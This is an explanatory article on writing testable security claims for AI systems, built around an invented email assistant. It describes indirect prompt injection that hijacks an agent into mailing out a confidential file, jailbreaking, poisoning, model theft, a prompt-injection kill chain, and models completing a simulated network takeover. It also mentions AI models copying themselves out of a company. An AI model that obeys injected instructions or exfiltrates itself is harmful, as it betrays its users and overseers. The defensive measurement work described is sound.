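# How to define testable security metrics for AI systems against specific attackers

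## What makes a security claim testable

A security metric for an AI system measures how well the system withstands a particular attacker. Engineers measure it while someone is trying to make the system fail, unlike exam accuracy or cost per query. An attacker chooses inputs, observes the results and adapts, so the metric depends on who the attacker is, what they can access and how long they keep trying. If a company calls its system "robust" or "secure" without specifying these, no test can confirm or refute the claim.

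### Attackers and accidents

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an old problem from communications engineering to show why an attacker changes the measurement. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. If noise has garbled a few characters, the two numbers almost certainly differ, and Bob knows there was an error. But if an attacker, Eve, alters the message and attaches a new checksum computed from her version, the numbers match and Bob doesn't notice the change. Even if the checksum has caught every accidental error for ten years, that record is no evidence that it can detect Eve's changes. To detect them, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

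The same gap separates two properties of an AI system that are often both called "robustness". A system that copes with misspellings, odd formatting and bad scans is robust to accidental variation, which occurs without regard to the system's weak points. A tester can estimate the failure rate by counting failures in a sample of ordinary inputs. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose that one message in a million makes the system misbehave (an invented figure). Ordinary users will hardly ever send that message, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time.

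Whether a test included an adversary matters more than whether it is labelled "safety" or "security". Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that, by convention, "AI safety" covers failures on non-malicious input and "AI security" covers failures on malicious input. He adds that the line blurs, for example when a user asks a chatbot for something without knowing that its designers meant to rule it out. Lin and colleagues also distinguish the two by intent, and note that other authors use "safety" for everything, including deliberate misuse.

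Ordinary software is largely predictable because programmers write the rules it follows. AI systems are harder to test because, according to Rescorla, a trained model's behaviour on a new input is not largely predictable, even when that input closely resembles its training inputs. Many models also answer the same input differently on different occasions, so a malicious message that fails once may work when sent again. Because one failed attack is weak evidence of security, security metrics for AI systems usually have to measure probabilities.

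### Who the attacker is

Security specialists start from a threat model, which describes the attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. Rescorla's threat model covers the company that provides the AI model, the sources of its training data, the customers who use it, the data they give it and the outside systems it contacts. Any of these can pose a threat. For designing a test, the most important distinction is between the system's user and everyone else.

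Misuse is an attack by the user, such as a customer who tries to get help with a weapon from a model whose provider forbids it. If the customer does this by talking the model past its refusals, it is usually called jailbreaking. Third-party manipulation is when someone who is neither the system's operator nor its user changes what an AI system does without authority. The victim is typically the user. The two need different tests because a jailbreaker can type anything and read every answer, whereas a third party may only be able to leave some text where the system will come across it, and may never see what the system did with it. Defences against one also work poorly against the other. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against a third party who asks it to forward a file, because that request is ordinary and is an attack only because of who made it.

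In an invented example, a company gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and sends mail. A small criminal group wants one confidential file. The company is the operator, the employee is the user, and the group is the third party, which can reach the assistant because anyone can email the company.

Rescorla's account of how such assistants work explains why that may be enough. A program around the model, called the agent wrapper, sends it the employee's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request to use one of them, such as "open this message". The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the employee, and this repeats until the model has an answer. A stranger's email therefore enters the model's input in the middle of a job, and the model has to judge which parts of that input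 are instructions from the employee and which are only material to read.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. In Rescorla's example, a malicious email causes the email agent summarising it to send out the user's mail. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the system. Lin and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for attacks that force a model past its own safety filters, where the attacker may be the user. Without further detail, a claim that a system resists prompt injection could refer to either attack.

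Hijacking is an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. The group has hijacked the assistant if the group's email makes it find the confidential file and mail it to them. An email that merely turns the assistant's summary into gibberish has an effect, but it isn't hijacking.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the finished model has a weakness or behaviour the attacker chose. Against the email assistant, the attacker would have to get text into a collection that the model's provider later uses for training, perhaps long before the company buys the product.

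Model theft targets the model itself. A thief may copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the provider's computers. In extraction, the thief instead asks the model many questions and builds an imitation from the answers. The company's assistant could keep behaving normally during either attack. A good result against indirect prompt injection is therefore no evidence about model theft or poisoning unless the test included them.

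### Claims that nothing could refute

Official and corporate documents are often much less detailed than this. The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the Code's release to 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may also show compliance by other means, and that the European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026.

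Measure 5.1 of the Code calls for safety mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a model further to remove its refusals.

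It is unclear what observation would prove that a provider had fallen short. If a tester gets past the mitigations once, after three weeks of work, the provider can reply that "sufficiently" never meant "perfectly". If a hundred testers try for an afternoon and all fail, a critic can reply that a serious attacker has more than an afternoon. Both replies are consistent with the text. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" in terms of what is suitable and necessary for the purpose, but has no entry for "robust" or "adversarial pressure". Both of the Code's examples involve people who use or possess the model. Neither involves a stranger's email, although the wording could cover one. The chapter also applies to models, so it does not directly cover the email assistant as a finished product.

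There is a case for leaving the wording open, because any number the drafters fixed in 2025 would have had to fit many different models and attacks that nobody had yet thought of. The Code instead leaves the detail to the providers. Each provider that signs must write a report on its model explaining how the mitigations fulfil Measure 5.1, where their limits lie, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. That last requirement comes close to making the provider state what would prove it wrong. The Code is already more definite about theft of the model. The provider must name the threat actors it means to keep out, and the glossary gives numbers for one class of them. A provider could therefore make Measure 5.1 precise in its own report, but the wording of the measure doesn't require it to.

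The companies' own documents have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, revised 2026) scores twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores each policy on them from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

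One group of criteria covers whether a company has fixed in advance how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches a given level of risk. In its framework, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sets the objective of "robustly resisting attempted manipulation and adversarial attacks". The evaluators objected that "robustly" needs a more precise definition, since much of a threshold's value comes from knowing beforehand what will count as robust. They also said that xAI should try to describe the attackers and their resources. They scored xAI 50% on the criterion for a qualitative threshold and 0% on the criterion for a quantitative one.

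The evaluators' scores are a fair guide to how much a company has put in writing, but a poor guide to whether anyone could check it. The evaluators gave 50% to a sentence that no test could contradict. On their scale, 50% means that the company has moderately addressed a criterion, with important gaps, and they are open about scoring whether a commitment is present without judging its quality. On theft, xAI's framework describes security good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That sentence includes an attacker and an event, yet it scored 25% and 0%, partly because xAI never explains "motivated" and partly because the sentence describes what the company has done without committing it to anything further.

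xAI does have numbers elsewhere. As Stelling and colleagues report, it will deploy a system only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. That claim can fail: put the questions to the model and count. As a claim about security it still lacks an attacker, because the threshold refers to a set of questions and to nobody in particular who asks them, rephrases them after a refusal, or comes back the next day with a better idea. A vague claim does not become a security metric merely by acquiring a percentage.

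### A template

A claim about security becomes testable once its author has filled in the following sentence:

> Actor **A**, with access **X** and budget **B**, starting at step **S**, achieves outcome **O** on system version **V** with probability at most **p** (or at a cost of at least **C**), as measured by test **T** on date **D**.

The actor is the attacker, described either as a type (such as a criminal group) or as an identified group. Access is what the attacker can see and interact with, and budget is the time, money and attempts they have. An attack step is one stage the attacker must complete, with a defined start and end. The outcome is the observable event that counts as the attacker's success.

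A testable security claim specifies the actor, budget, starting step and outcome, which prevents arguments about them after the test. If the claim has no actor and no budget, the provider can dismiss any successful attack as requiring unrealistic skill, and a critic can attribute any failed attack to a lack of effort. Without a starting step, two teams can report very different numbers for the same product because one began with the malicious email already open in the assistant and the other had to get it past the spam filter first. Without a defined outcome, people can disagree about whether a partial success counts.

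The version matters because one product name can cover many different systems. Models too, according to the Code's glossary, may exist in several versions with different tools and mitigations. New tools are among the changes that require a provider to update its report. An email assistant that could only read mail last month but can send it today is a different target. The test and its date belong in the claim because attackers learn, and a result from March reflects what the testers knew how to do then.

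The two ways of stating the number are closely related. Write P(b) for the probability that the actor achieves the outcome after spending b. The first version fixes the budget and limits the probability:

P(B) ≤ p

The second fixes a level of success, call it q, and puts a floor under the cost of reaching it:

the smallest b for which P(b) ≥ q is at least C

Both can be read from the same curve. The cost version is incomplete without q, the attacker's chance of success, because reaching a one-in-ten chance usually costs much less than reaching near certainty.

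A security claim is testable if it is specific enough that a test result could count against it. Suppose a company states that a given attacker, on a given budget, succeeds with probability at most 2%. A tester then plays the role of that attacker in 100 separate runs, each with the full budget, and succeeds in 30. The claim is false for any practical purpose. One success would have been compatible with it, though it would have disproved a claim that the attack never works. "Sufficiently robust" is not testable because it doesn't specify what result would contradict it. A testable claim can still be false, or useless because it concerns an attacker nobody worries about.

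### A safe with a number on it

Makers of safes have long worked with complete metrics of this kind. UL, an American product-testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, has a standard for burglary-resistant safes, UL 687. The scope of ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) lists classes such as TL-15 and TL-30 for resistance to tools, TRTL-30 for torches and tools, and TXTL-60X6 for torches, explosives and tools. Testers attack the door and front face for TL-15 and TL-30, and the door and body for classes with "X6" in the name.

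*A TL Rated Safe Guide*, from the dealer American Security Safes, describes the test for a TL-15 rating. Two testers have 15 minutes to attack the safe with tools that include chisels, picking tools, hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet and drills of up to half an inch. Only time with a tool on the safe counts toward the limit, according to Safe and Vault Store. TL-30 allows 30 minutes and adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works, so they start better informed than most burglars. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, they succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch opening right through the door or front face. A round hole of that area is a little over 2¾ inches across, which is too small for most hands.

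Put into the template, the TL-15 rating reads roughly as follows:

> Two professional testers (A) start in front of a locked safe (S) of the model that carries the label (V). They have the blueprints, free access to the door and front face (X), and the listed tools (B). Under the UL 687 test (T) in its 2011 edition (standing in for D), they need more than 15 minutes of net working time (C) to open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face (O).

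Anyone who doubts the claim can test it by buying the safe, hiring two people and timing their attack. A separate standard for residential containers, such as gun safes, takes the same form. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes its three levels. The lowest is a five-minute attack by one technician with common hand tools. The next is a ten-minute attack by two technicians with more aggressive tools, who try to make a six-square-inch opening. At the top level, the technicians use the most advanced tools, and the container must limit them to a two-square-inch opening. A buyer can see whether each level changes the attacker, the time allowed or the size of the opening.

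A small slip in how the outcome is worded can change whether a safe passes a test. Safe and Vault Store writes of a 6-inch square opening, while other dealers write of an opening of six square inches. Taken literally, a 6-inch square has an area of 36 square inches, so a safe in which testers made a ten-square-inch hole would pass under Safe and Vault Store's wording and fail under the other dealers' wording.

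The rating is also narrow. It covers only a physical attack on the safe itself, after the burglar has dealt with the alarm and the front door. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Electronic Safes* (2025) reports findings by two researchers, Omo and Rowley, about a widely used family of electronic safe locks. One of their two techniques exploits a feature meant for locksmiths. By Omo's account, it needs no special hardware and seems to open almost any lock of that make. The article does not mention UL 687, and the finding would not contradict a TL-15 rating, which covers fifteen minutes of resistance to tools such as drills and pry bars, not resistance to someone who can produce the code. Because the claim is complete, a buyer who reads the label as "burglars cannot get in" can see where that reading goes beyond it.

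### The email assistant's claim

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant tells the company, "Our assistant is robust against prompt injection." The table compares this claim with the unfilled template.

| Part of the template | In the vendor's sentence | Still to be stated |
|---|---|---|
| Actor A | – | who is in the criminal group, and their skills |
| Access X | – | what they can put in front of the assistant, and what they see of the result |
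| Budget B | – | their time, money and number of attempts |
| Step S | – | where in the attack the test begins |
| Outcome O | "prompt injection" | the event that counts as the group's success |
| Probability p or cost C | "robust" | the limit that the vendor is claiming |
| Version V | "our assistant" | the model, tools, filters and settings |
| Test T | – | who plays the group, by what method, and who judges |
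| Date D | – | when the test took place |

Suppose the assistant opens the group's email, follows the hidden instructions, finds the confidential file and drafts a message to the group with the file attached. Outgoing mail with attachments needs the employee's approval, and she deletes the draft. The vendor says the assistant resisted the attack, since no file left the company. The company's security staff say it did everything the attackers told it to do except send the email. The vendor's original security claim provides no way to decide who is right.

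## Describing the attacker so that a tester can play the part

The vendor's claim about the email assistant doesn't specify an attacker. Adding "a small criminal group" helps a little, but two security firms could still run very different tests and both truthfully report that they had tested the assistant against such a group. One might have a junior employee write a few malicious emails in an afternoon, while the other might assign six specialists for a month and buy them a copy of the assistant to practise on.

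A tester can act on an attacker label once someone turns it into a budget, which has to cover the number of people, their skill, time and money, what they know about the system, the access they start with, how many tries they get, and how much they mind being caught. The last item is easy to forget. A group that hopes to rob the same company again next year has to avoid attracting attention, so it can't send the company a thousand emails in an hour, as a group that doesn't care about being noticed could.

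These items partly substitute for each other, so leaving one unlimited can make the limits on the others ineffective. If attackers can send any number of emails, a group that knows nothing about the assistant's filters can learn how they behave by trial and error. If a claim gives two amateurs two weeks but doesn't limit their money, it also covers any specialists they could afford to hire.

Access depends on the attacker as much as on the system. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated way to rank the attacks that threaten a machine-learning system. The system's owner answers a questionnaire with one threat actor in mind, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. One question is how easily that actor can manipulate the model's inputs digitally. For the email assistant, an outsider would score high on this. The software turns the answers into values between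 zero and one and combines them with success rates from published research. The ranking helps an owner decide which attacks to worry about first, but a tester couldn't work from it, because a feasibility of 0.7 can't be converted into a number of hours or emails.

### The EU Code and RAND's five levels

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a usable budget. Measure 6.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires a provider to name threat actors in a "Security Goal". The goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and insiders, and the provider must consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

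The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations roughly comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, such as servers and tools, but no access to the target organisation. The definition is detailed enough to be useful to a tester, but "several months" could mean three or nine, and it doesn't specify how much the attackers know about the system, how many attempts they can make or how willing they are to risk being caught.

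The definition of insider threats is much less specific. It lists people who might qualify, from senior managers to industrial spies, and includes AI models that copy themselves out of the company, but it doesn't specify a headcount, time limit or budget. It also includes accidental leakage, which has no attacker for a tester to play.

The Code's figures closely follow a category that RAND, an American research organisation, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of AI research know-how.

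| Level | People | Time | Money | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | one, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | none |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
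| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure built over decades |

The Code describes outside attackers almost exactly as OC3 does, but with amounts in euros instead of dollars. A provider that signs the Code must also describe how far its protections align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

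Unlike the Code, RAND puts outsiders and insiders in the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the defences overlap only in part. That grouping suits a company planning its defences, and RAND built a matching set of security levels for defenders. It is less useful to a tester, because a disgruntled researcher with a password and ten outsiders with a million dollars start with different access and resources. RAND scored each attack's feasibility for a level by using whichever actor in that level was best at it. The OC3 scores taken together may therefore not describe any real attacker, since some may assume an insider's access and others a syndicate's money.

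The gaps between levels are wide. From OC2 to OC3, the budget rises a hundredfold and the headcount tenfold, so a company's claim to withstand OC2 doesn't cover most of the criminal groups in between. The lower levels are still a better basis for a test, because the experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. On attacks specific to AI, they agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible the attacks were.

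The attacker's level hardly matters for some attacks. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study rated threats that work through people as highly feasible at all five levels. For example, an employee who talks too freely at a party can reveal the same secret to an amateur or a spy.

Neither scheme makes clear what the money has to pay for. A million euros for ten people over four months is EUR 25,000 per person per month, enough for good wages and some equipment. If the attackers work for a share of the proceeds, they can spend the whole million on tools. RAND adds that the usual way of pricing an attack can mislead. An analyst might estimate that a tool that runs code through a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, half of an OC3 budget. A state group that has already built such a tool for another operation pays far less to use it again. A budget should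 therefore list what the attackers already own on the first day.

### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluator plays an attacker with Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High "attack potential" and tries to break into the product. The evaluator searches public information for known weaknesses and, at higher levels of analysis, also analyses the evidence the developer has supplied about the product.

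Attack potential is a sum of points. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, sets out the five factors in the general method:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
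| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (multiple bespoke) |

An attack that needs more points is harder, and a product resists attackers at a given level if no attack they are capable of works against it. According to *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body FMV, an evaluation for resistance to Basic attackers would not consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more. The evaluator only has to report remaining weaknesses that require Enhanced-Basic potential, one category above Basic.

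A variant for smartcards scores each attack twice, once for identifying it and once for exploiting it. If the total is 0 to 15, the product gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

O'Donoghue applies this variant to a real attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, which holds secrets such as encryption keys. The attack combined four flaws. Each flaw scores 6 to 8 points for identification, because one expert with one phone and standard equipment could find it within a week or a month. Exploitation would add more points.

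Scored separately at this stage, each flaw gets 6 to 8 points, far below the 16 needed for Basic. However, the attacker needed all four flaws, and their scores add up to between 24 and 32, which ranges from Enhanced-Basic to High. Adding the scores overstates the difficulty because the attacker can use the same expert for all four flaws, while scoring each flaw alone understates it. O'Donoghue lists attacks with several parts among the things the smartcard method doesn't really account for. The evaluator therefore has to choose how to score them, and the same attack can look easy or demanding depending on that choice. His example also assumes that the attacker already controls another program on the phone, which is a generous starting point.

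More broadly, he complains that people use the smartcard method on products it was never meant for because few established alternatives exist. Two of its factors, the number of sample devices and the difficulty of removing a chip's packaging, have little to do with remote attacks. He also questions whether a rating should count conditions such as the victim having to open a file. The email assistant has such a condition, because the group's email has no effect until the assistant reads it.

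The general method gives the criminal group 0 points for standard equipment, 0 for public knowledge and very few for two weeks' work. Expertise and window of opportunity would have to account for almost everything that makes the attack hard. The method has no separate factor for the number of emails the group may send.

The distinction between identification and exploitation is still worth borrowing. Many companies may use the same assistant, so a group that has found an email that works can send it to all of them with almost no extra effort. Another group can copy the email without the skill to write it. A claim about an attacker with few resources should therefore state whether the group must invent its own attack or may start from published ones.

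The Code and RAND describe people, so their schemes are better for choosing an attacker. A company can look at a row of RAND's table and judge whether anyone like that would bother to attack it. Common Criteria assigns points to an attack after someone has found it, which is useful when that person had more time or information than the attacker in the claim.

### A type of attacker or a named group

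All three schemes describe types of attacker, but a company may care about a specific group, such as one that has just robbed a competitor. Testers can then use adversary emulation: they read reports of the group's past break-ins, list its techniques in order and carry out the same kinds of action against a test system. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a catalogue called ATT&CK of techniques that attackers have used against ordinary computer systems. It has also tested commercial security products by imitating the recorded methods of particular groups. One round imitated APT29, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

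Emulation makes it harder to dispute that a test is realistic, because every action in the test has a precedent. Testers can also run the same attack against several products. But the group may do something new next time, and a product that stops every recorded technique could fail on the first unrecorded one. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those taking place, and that most advanced groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. A good result is therefore evidence that a product can stop the group's known methods, but weaker evidence that it can stop whatever else the group might do.

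Testers emulating attacks on AI systems have much less information to work with. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews sources that could supply threat intelligence for AI, which is organised information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The most useful source for emulation is MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK that describes techniques against AI systems, such as data poisoning. A tester can choose plausible techniques from ATLAS, but to emulate a particular group, the tester also needs to know which techniques that group used, in what order and with what tools.

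The incident databases rarely hold that information. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, its core fields include the date, the organisation that allegedly deployed the system, the people harmed and the system involved, but not the attacker. Attacker intent is recorded in optional classifications, which most reports lack. Many of the incidents, such as the one in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, had no attacker. The AI Vulnerability Database lists 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, and concentrates on weaknesses from the development phase.

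If there is no record of a group hijacking assistants, testers can still use records of similar groups' conventional attacks. Past frauds may show how many emails such a group sends, what kinds of file it looks for and how quickly it gives up. The testers then have to work out how the group would attack the assistant, using techniques from ATLAS and a budget set for a type of attacker. They should state in their report which actions have a precedent and which are guesses, so that readers don't mistake the whole test for an emulation of a real group.

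### The gap between attacker and tester

A precise budget makes it possible to compare the attacker with the people hired to play the part. Take the Code's ten professionals, read "several months" as four, and count 160 working hours in a month:

10 people × 4 months × 160 hours = 6,400 hours

A modest security test might employ two people for two weeks:

2 people × 2 weeks × 40 hours = 160 hours

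The testers have a fortieth of the attackers' time, and the Code does little to close this gap. It says that providers should carry out "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check that their protections meet the Security Goal, but it sets no minimum number of hours. For evaluations of what a model can do, it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases. Even if two security testers had the same 20 days, they would work 320 hours, a twentieth of the attackers' time.

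If the testers fail, the result says little about attackers with forty times as long. Suppose that every 160 hours of work brings a 2% chance of success, whatever happened before (an invented figure). A single test would then almost always end in failure. The chance that the full-sized attacker succeeds at least once in forty such periods is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

A real attacker's chance of success changes over time. It rises as the attacker learns from failures and falls as they run out of ideas. A 160-hour test can't show which effect is stronger over the following 6,240 hours.

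The company can make up part of the difference by giving its testers things the attackers would have to work for. People who test burglary-resistant safes receive the blueprints for this reason. Testers of the email assistant could have the source code, the filter settings and a log of everything the assistant does with their emails. They could also have a head start, such as ready-made sending accounts or an email that is already past the spam filter. Suppose the ten attackers would spend 4,000 of their 6,400 hours on work the company can hand over (again an invented figure). The testers' 160 hours would then be a fifteenth of the attackers' remaining 2,400, up from a fortieth of the total but still far short.

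Testers with extra access may find an attack that the real group could never have found. Scoring the attack afterwards helps correct for this. The testers record what they used and estimate the resources the attacker in the claim would have needed for the same attack. If they found a weakness only by reading the source code, someone should check whether it can also be found from outside before counting it as a success for the criminal group. This check isn't needed if the attacker in the claim has stolen the code.

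Other advantages are harder to give testers. Two generalists can't learn in a fortnight what ten specialists know, even with the source code. Attackers with several months can wait for a careless software update or for the head of security to go on holiday. They can also bribe or blackmail an employee, which no lawful test can fully copy. Both methods appear on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of ways to steal research secrets. The most capable groups may also have techniques unknown to outsiders, which a company therefore can't give its testers.

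A company that can pay for only 160 hours of testing can make a claim about a 160-hour attacker, which the test measures directly. Or it can make a claim about a 6,400-hour attacker and add a separate argument about the untested hours, which readers can judge for themselves.

### Budgets in human hours go stale

Both options assume that an hour of an attacker's work achieves about the same from one year to the next. AI tools have made that assumption unsafe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours.

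In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates without any new release.

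With only ten attempts for each version, luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six. It matters more that any attempts succeeded, because until then a company could reasonably assume that two criminals without expert skills would not get through all 32 steps. If they can obtain a model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, they need a little over three attempts on average, or fewer than two if the model succeeds in six out of ten.

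The simulation was easier than a real break-in in several ways. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, notes that the model started inside a network with no active security monitoring and no defensive tools. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also says these tests cover what happens after an attacker has gained access. Without active monitoring, the results don't show whether the model would have been caught. They also don't measure how well AI tools help a stranger hijack an email assistant. They do show that people can now buy some work that used to require an expert's time.

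Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model did better when AISI gave it more computing resources. An attacker can therefore buy something like skill, so a budget that lists money and skill separately has to account for attackers who use money in place of skill.

RAND's levels are partly protected against this change because they define an operation by what it is comparable to. If two criminals with good AI tools can do what ten professionals used to do, their operation belongs in OC3 and the definition can stay the same. The company still needs to revise its judgement about which real groups belong in which level, along with any test plan that gives the testers a fixed number of hours. Common Criteria has a similar problem because elapsed time can earn an attack more points than any other factor. O'Donoghue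 lists AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a weakness and build an attack.

Help Net Security cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit research group, that the software-engineering capability of AI has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year. A year-old description of an attacker's abilities therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it, although software engineering isn't the same as attacking an assistant and the trend may not continue. The claim should state which AI tools the attacker may use and as of what date, and the testers should use the same ones.

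### The group that attacks the email assistant

The first parts of the assistant's claim can now be filled in. Every figure and detail here is invented:

> The **actor (A)** is a pair of people who make their living from email fraud. They write convincing messages and can use common hacking tools, but have no special training in AI. They want one confidential file and would like to remain unnoticed. Their **access (X)** is that of outsiders. They have no account at the company, no help from an employee and no view of what the assistant does, apart from any email it sends them. They know what the vendor has published about the product. Their **budget (B)** is two weeks of full-time work and EUR 5,000, which pays for equipment and services but not for their own time. They may use published attacks and any AI tool on public sale at the date of the test, and may buy a copy of the assistant to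 practise on. They send at most 20 emails to each mailbox, because they expect more to attract attention.

The group is close to RAND's OC2 in time and money, but has two people instead of one. It is far smaller than the Code's team of ten professionals, so a good result against the group would not support a claim about that team. The group's two weeks of work come to 160 hours, which two testers can match, so they won't need to estimate what the group might have done with more time than the test allowed. They will have to limit themselves to the group's knowledge and view of the system.

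The limit of 20 emails applies only to emails that reach the company, so the group can first test as many as it likes on its own copy of the assistant. The limit also applies to each mailbox separately, so the same two people could send 1,000 emails to a company with 50 mailboxes. They need only one of those emails to work.

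## Choosing which step of the attack to measure

For one of the group's emails to get the confidential file out of the company, the spam filter has to let the email in, the assistant has to read it and follow its instructions, and the file has to leave without being blocked. Testers can measure any one of these steps or the whole sequence, and the results can differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Splitting an attack into steps

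Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain or kill chain. According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes the steps an attacker takes and lists common techniques for each. For each step of an attack, a defender looks for weaknesses in the product that would let someone complete it. If every step has such a weakness, the attack is a threat to that product.

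This exercise gives a yes or no answer rather than the rate a metric needs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also object that the defender has to see into every part of the system, which few buyers of AI products can do, and has to start again for each new attack. They would rather begin with the system's components and work out what an attacker could do to each one. Starting again matters less when the test concerns one attack by one group, but the company still can't see much of what happens inside the vendor's product.

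*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a seven-stage chain for attacks on AI assistants and agents. In initial access, the malicious text gets into the model's input. In privilege escalation, the attacker jailbreaks the model, and in reconnaissance, the attacker uses the model to find out what it can reach. The attack may then remain in the assistant's memory or stored documents (persistence), receive new instructions from the attacker (command and control) and spread to other programs or users (lateral movement). The last stage is the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

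Brodt and colleagues' definition of initial access is a good model for testers because a computer can log both its start and its end. Initial access starts when the attacker acts to plant the text, for example by sending a calendar invitation, and ends when the text is in the model's input. Jailbreaking is harder to define because it concerns the model's tendency to do what its makers trained it to refuse, and Brodt and colleagues concede that the boundary between injection and jailbreaking is often unclear.

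Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once. The criminal group, for example, might not need to jailbreak the assistant, since it already forwards files every day. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) advises against forcing attacks into a sequential diagram. Even counting stages is difficult. In their review of 36 studies and incidents, Brodt and colleagues give the number of attacks that went through four or more stages as at least 21 in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction.

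A published chain is therefore most useful as a checklist of steps that testers might have forgotten. The boundaries should go where the system under test leaves a record. For the email assistant, four steps are enough:

| Step | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | the group sends an email to an employee | the email is in the employee's inbox |
| Reading | the email is in the inbox | its text enters the model's input |
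| Hijacking | the text enters the model's input | the assistant issues a send call with the confidential file attached and an outside address |
| Exit | the assistant issues the send call | the message leaves the company |

A send call is the model's structured request to the agent wrapper to send a message. The exit step covers the whole outbound check, including the employee's approval of mail with attachments. Mail server and wrapper logs would show when each step began and ended.

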